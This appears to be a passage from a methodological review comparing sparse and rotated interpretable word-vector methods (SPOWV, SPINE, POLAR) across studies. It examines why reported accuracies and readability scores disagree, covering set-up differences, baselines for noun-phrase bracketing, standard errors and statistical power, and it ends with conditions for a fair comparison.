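The training corpus can't explain the gap between Faruqui and colleagues and Subramanian and colleagues, because both started from the same public vectors, GloVe trained on 6 billion words of Wikipedia and newswire and Word2Vec trained on 100 billion words of Google News. Joining or averaging the three word vectors doesn't explain it either, since SPOWV gained accuracy both ways. The number of inputs to the classifier can also be ruled out, because Park and colleagues' averaged vectors and Subramanian and colleagues' joined vectors both had 3,000 numbers per phrase.

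The remaining differences are the length of each word's code, the vocabulary and the classifier. Subramanian and colleagues cut SPOWV to 1,000 dimensions to match SPINE but kept the other recommended settings, which Faruqui and colleagues had chosen for codes three times as long. The short codes still beat the original vectors on the question-type and computer-news tests, so they must have kept much of the information about topics. Bracketing may depend on finer distinctions that the short codes lost.

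Subramanian and colleagues also kept only the 17,000 most frequent words and gave every other word a vector of zeros. If 5% of the words in the phrases were missing, about one phrase in seven would have at least one zero vector. These zero vectors probably lowered the score of the original GloVe vectors, which was 73.1% instead of 77.9%. But they affect the original and sparse vectors alike, so they are a weaker explanation for why the original and sparse scores differ.

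SPOWV also lost accuracy on bracketing in Xia and Zhu's later rerun, but that doesn't settle why the studies disagree. Their scores for the original vectors were within 0.3 points of Subramanian and colleagues', which suggests that they used much the same set-up. Running 3,000-number codes through that set-up would show whether length is the cause.

### The original vectors' scores differ too

If the tests were comparable, the untransformed vectors should score about the same in every study. They don't.

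| Study | Original vectors | Question type | Sentiment | Computer news | Noun phrase bracketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | GloVe, Wikipedia and newswire | 76.2 | 77.7 | 79.7 | 77.9 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe, Wikipedia and newswire | 82.8 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 73.1 |
| Mathew and colleagues | GloVe, web pages | 96.2 | 80.8 | 80.4 | 76.4 |
| Faruqui and colleagues | Word2Vec, Google News | 77.8 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 80.1 |
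| Subramanian and colleagues | Word2Vec, Google News | 88.4 | 73.5 | 72.7 | 78.1 |
| Mathew and colleagues | Word2Vec, Google News | 95.4 | 81.6 | 73.7 | 79.2 |
| Park and colleagues | Word2Vec, Wikipedia | 92.0 | 74.1 | not tested | 81.2 |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | Word2Vec, web pages and Wikipedia | 96.9 | 81.2 | 83.8 | 68.6 |

GloVe's scores on question type span 20 points across these studies, but none of the transformations changed its score on that test by more than 7.5 points. Even with the same file of Google News vectors, three groups got 77.8%, 88.4% and 95.4%.

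The studies disagree partly because they used different classifiers. Faruqui and colleagues used only logistic regression, while the later groups chose from two or three kinds of classifier. *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018) introduced a standard program for testing sentence vectors because minor differences in set-up can lead to very different results on small datasets. In its tests of averaged GloVe vectors, replacing logistic regression with a small neural network raised accuracy from 83.0% to 85.2% on question type and from 80.3% to 82.3% on sentiment. In seven of POLAR's 12 comparisons that involve a trained classifier, the change was less than two points, which is smaller than either of those gains.

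The small vocabulary probably explains another part of the disagreement. Subramanian and colleagues' GloVe scores were six to eight points lower than those of Faruqui and colleagues on sentiment, computer news and religion news, but 6.6 points higher on question type. A 17,000-word vocabulary can leave out the fairly rare words that are informative in reviews and news articles, but it includes words like *who*, *where* and *how many*, which matter more for classifying questions.

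The sentiment scores also come from different test sets. Faruqui and colleagues used 9,613 positive and negative sentences, 1,821 of them for testing. Subramanian and colleagues describe the same task but list 11,584 sentences, 2,166 of them for testing. The extra 1,971 sentences may include some neutral ones, which the treebank also contains.

The highest question-type scores are hard to believe. Conneau and Kiela list 96.1% as the best result at the time for a system trained specifically for this task, which could use word order. Mathew and colleagues report 96.2% for a plain average of GloVe vectors, and Panigrahi and colleagues report 96.9% for Word2Vec and 98.0% for SPOWV. Both groups used the evaluation code that Subramanian and colleagues released, but the scores in their SPINE paper are much lower. The released code may differ from the version used for that paper, or the later groups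 may have made changes they don't describe. Either way, comparing these scores with anyone else's would be unwise.

The way Mathew and colleagues chose classifiers has too small an effect to explain the disagreement between studies. For sentiment, they trained several classifiers and reported the best *test* accuracy, instead of choosing one on the development set. For question type, they reported the best accuracy without saying which set it came from. Suppose three classifiers are equally good and each score has a random error of 0.9 points, which is about right for 1,821 sentences. If the errors are independent, the best score will be about 0.8 points too high on average. In practice, the classifiers tend to fail on the same sentences, so the bias is smaller. It also raises the scores of the original and POLAR vectors alike.

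Where the vectors differ, the corpus can matter more than the method. Guillot and colleagues used one corpus of 100 million words and one of 11 million. Word2Vec's correlation on WordSim-353 was 0.65 with the larger corpus and 0.50 with the smaller one. On another similarity list, SPINE scored higher than Word2Vec with the larger corpus (0.60 to 0.57) but lower with the smaller one (0.39 to 0.46). Scores varied little across their ten training runs, so a single unusual run does not explain the reversal.

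### What a rule with no vectors scores on bracketing

Accuracy on bracketing looks respectable at 70% or 80%, but Lazaridou, Vecchi and Baroni (2013), in *Fish transporters and miracle homes*, who built the dataset, also measured how well much simpler methods do. The phrases fall into four groups:

| Pattern | Example | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| adjective (noun noun) | local (phone company) | 1,296 |
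| (adjective noun) noun | (crude oil) sector | 343 |
| noun (noun noun) | miracle (home run) | 164 |
| (noun noun) noun | (blood pressure) medicine | 424 |

The last two words belong together in 1,460 of the 2,227 phrases, so a program that always gives this answer is right 65.6% of the time.

A slightly better rule groups the last two words if the first word is an adjective, and otherwise groups the first two. Lazaridou and colleagues measured 77.3% for this rule, which is higher than any score in Subramanian and colleagues' study except the 78.1% for the original Word2Vec vectors. It is also higher than GloVe's scores in the POLAR study, both before the change of dimensions (76.4%) and after (75.7%).

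Word vectors contain a lot of information about parts of speech, so a classifier could get most of its accuracy on this task by learning the same rule. That would explain why averaging the three vectors lowers accuracy so little. The average loses the order of the words, but the second and third words are always nouns, so any adjective in the phrase must be the first word. Park and colleagues got 81.2% with averaged Word2Vec vectors, while Faruqui and colleagues got 80.1% with joined ones. A bracketing score may therefore mostly measure how easily a classifier can tell adjectives from nouns, and a transformation that makes them harder to tell apart would lower accuracy even if it kept all other information.

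Scoring higher than the rule requires knowing which words go together. Lazaridou and colleagues reached 81.2% with a measure of how much more often than chance each adjacent pair of words occurs in a large corpus, and 85.6% after adding features that use word vectors to estimate how plausible each grouping is. The useful range of the test is therefore roughly 66% to 86%, and a gain of four points covers a fifth of it.

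Panigrahi and colleagues' scores are the lowest in this range. Word2Vec's 68.6% is only three points above the score from always giving the same answer, and SPINE's 66.5% is less than one point above it. Their classifiers evidently learned very little from any of the vectors, so we can infer almost nothing about SPOWV or Word2Vec from their near-tie in that study.

### Which changes are larger than chance

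A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different score. If a classifier's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ items, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A cautious estimate of the standard error of a change between two scores is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2}$. A change of more than about two standard errors is conventionally considered unlikely to be chance. None of the groups published standard errors for these scores, but they can be calculated from the accuracies and test set sizes. The table gives changes and standard errors in percentage points.

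| Study | Method and source | Test | Items | Change | Standard error | Change divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | SPOWV, GloVe | Bracketing | 2,004 | +4.4 | 1.26 | 3.5 |
| Faruqui and colleagues | SPOWV, Word2Vec | Bracketing | 2,004 | +1.5 | 1.24 | 1.2 |
| Park and colleagues | SPOWV, Word2Vec | Bracketing | 2,227 | +2.4 | 1.14 | 2.1 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | SPOWV, GloVe | Bracketing | 2,004 | −2.8 | 1.42 | 2.0 |
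| Subramanian and colleagues | SPOWV, Word2Vec | Bracketing | 2,004 | −5.9 | 1.36 | 4.4 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | SPINE, Word2Vec | Bracketing | 2,004 | −2.7 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | SPINE, GloVe | Question type | 500 | +5.4 | 2.22 | 2.4 |
| Mathew and colleagues | POLAR, Word2Vec | Bracketing | 2,227 | −3.1 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Mathew and colleagues | POLAR, Word2Vec | Sports news | 796 | −2.5 | 1.24 | 2.0 |
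| Mathew and colleagues | POLAR, Word2Vec | Religion news | 717 | +3.7 | 1.98 | 1.9 |
| Mathew and colleagues | POLAR, Word2Vec | Computer news | 777 | −2.0 | 2.26 | 0.9 |
| Mathew and colleagues | POLAR, GloVe | Sentiment | 1,821 | +1.0 | 1.29 | 0.8 |
| Mathew and colleagues | POLAR, Word2Vec | Question type | 500 | +0.4 | 1.30 | 0.3 |

Some bracketing tests have 2,004 items because the researchers used one of the ten parts for tuning.

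The results for SPOWV differ by more than chance would explain. The change in accuracy from using SPOWV in Faruqui and colleagues' study differs from that in Subramanian and colleagues' study by 7.2 points for GloVe and 7.4 for Word2Vec. Each difference is about four standard errors. Both groups probably measured real effects of the vectors and set-ups they used.

The standard errors in the table are somewhat too large, because the original and transformed vectors face the same test items and tend to fail on the same ones. A better test counts only the items on which the two versions differ. If $b$ items went from right to wrong and $c$ went from wrong to right, the change in standard errors is roughly

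$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

On sports news, POLAR's drop from 94.7% to 92.2% means it got about 20 more of the 796 articles wrong. If 30 articles went from right to wrong and 10 went the other way, $z$ is 3.2, which is strong evidence of a real loss. If the numbers were 60 and 40, $z$ is only 2.0. We would need the predictions for each article to tell which case is closer to the truth.

On the question test, POLAR raised accuracy from 95.4% to 95.8%, or from 477 correct answers to 479. Mathew and colleagues single out this result as one where POLAR did better than the original vectors, but it is no evidence of an improvement. Even if POLAR corrected two wrong answers and introduced no new errors, $z$ would be only 1.4.

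Of POLAR's 12 comparisons with a trained classifier, only the Word2Vec losses on bracketing and sports news reach two standard errors by the cautious estimate. If the tests were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one result that large would be 46%. The bracketing loss is the more convincing of the two.

A change smaller than two standard errors may still be real. *NLPStatTest* (2020), a toolkit for comparing language-processing systems, notes that researchers in the field rarely calculate statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real effect. Suppose a transformation truly raises accuracy by two percentage points on a news task with 750 test articles, correcting the results for 6% of the articles and introducing errors in another 4%. A significance test would detect this gain only about 41% of the time.

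Low power also distorts the gains that researchers do detect. In this example, a gain has to be at least 2.3 points to be significant, so every significant gain overstates the true gain of two points, and the average one would be about 3.1 points. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) concludes that underpowered experiments are widespread in language processing, and that significant improvements from small samples tend to exaggerate the true effect or even get its direction wrong. The larger gains on the news tasks may therefore be exaggerated, since each task has fewer than 800 test articles.

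### Readability scores depend on the set-up as well

The studies disagree about how readable SPOWV is even more than they do about its accuracy.

| Study | Dimensions tested | Measure | Original | SPOWV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | 25 with the highest variance in each of four sets | intruders found, average of three judges | 57% | 71% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, GloVe | 300, at random for SPOWV | intruders found, majority of three judges | 23% | 28% |
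| Subramanian and colleagues, Word2Vec | 300, at random for SPOWV | intruders found, majority of three judges | 26% | 42% |
| Park and colleagues, GloVe | all | distance ratio | 1.095 | 1.050 |
| Park and colleagues, Word2Vec | all | distance ratio | 1.258 | 1.089 |

SPOWV is clearly more readable than the original vectors in the first study and less readable in the last. The five-point gain for GloVe in the second study is only about 1.5 standard errors. Choosing the dimensions with the highest variance may have raised Faruqui and colleagues' scores, but Templeton got a high score with randomly picked dimensions, so this is probably not the whole explanation. The shorter codes may again be a cause.

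The results also depend on how researchers combine the judges' answers. If each judge finds the intruder 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three finds it about 78% of the time. Subramanian and colleagues' scoring method therefore gives readable dimensions higher scores than the other method does, yet their figures for SPOWV are far lower.

Ties are a smaller problem. When all three judges chose different words, Subramanian and colleagues picked one answer at random, while Panigrahi and colleagues counted the question as a failure. The judges all disagreed on 9% of the questions about SPINE's Word2Vec-based vectors, so the random picks could have added up to three points to its score of 74.8%. They all disagreed on 11% of the questions about Word2Sense, which all counted as failures. SPINE's possible three-point gain is larger than the half-point gap between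 the two methods' published scores.

SPINE's score fell from 75% to 36% when Prouteau and colleagues tested it in French, with a much larger vocabulary and a different question format. At least two judges gave the same answer on 58% of the questions about SPINE, compared with 91% in the original study, though judges in the French study could also mark an answer as uncertain, which made agreement harder. They also took longer over the first questions than the later ones, so practice affects how people do the test.

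Park and colleagues' distance ratio avoids the differences between judges, but it uses the vectors under test to measure distances between words, and SPOWV changes those distances. None of these scores is a fixed property of a method, so a readability score from one study can't be combined with an accuracy score from another to estimate a trade-off.

### What a fair comparison would need

No study meets all the conditions for a fair comparison, but most of them are cheap.

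1. **The same starting point.** Every method would transform the same public file of original vectors, with the same vocabulary and the same treatment of missing words.
2. **The same length.** Rotated vectors already have as many numbers as the originals. Sparse vectors need a control of their own length, which a random rotation of the finished sparse vectors provides. It keeps every distance and all the information but makes the dimensions unreadable. Any difference in accuracy between the two versions must then come from the axes.
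3. **A fixed classifier.** The researchers would choose the classifier before seeing any test scores and tune it in the same way for every set of vectors. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty can't benefit from better axes, so they would also need a random forest or an L1 penalty, with separate scores for each. Conneau and Kiela's program shows that such a standard is practical, though it includes neither bracketing nor any measure of readability.
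4. **Repeated runs.** Word2Vec, SPINE and random forests all depend on random choices. Ten runs of each, as in Guillot and colleagues' study, would show how much of a difference comes from the method.
5. **Both measurements on the same dimensions.** The judges would see a random sample of dimensions from exactly the vectors that the classifier used, without knowing which method produced them. Bourgeade and colleagues came close to this by using the same three judges for every method, but their sets of vectors came from different corpora.
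6. **Predictions for every test item.** Publishing them would let anyone calculate $b$ and $c$. For bracketing, the 65.6% and 77.3% baselines belong in the same table.

Larger test sets would cost more but may be necessary. If two sets of vectors give different results on 10% of the items, a test needs about 1,950 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. The bracketing data are just large enough for that. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 7,800 items, and TREC's 500 questions are only enough to reliably detect differences of about four points or more.
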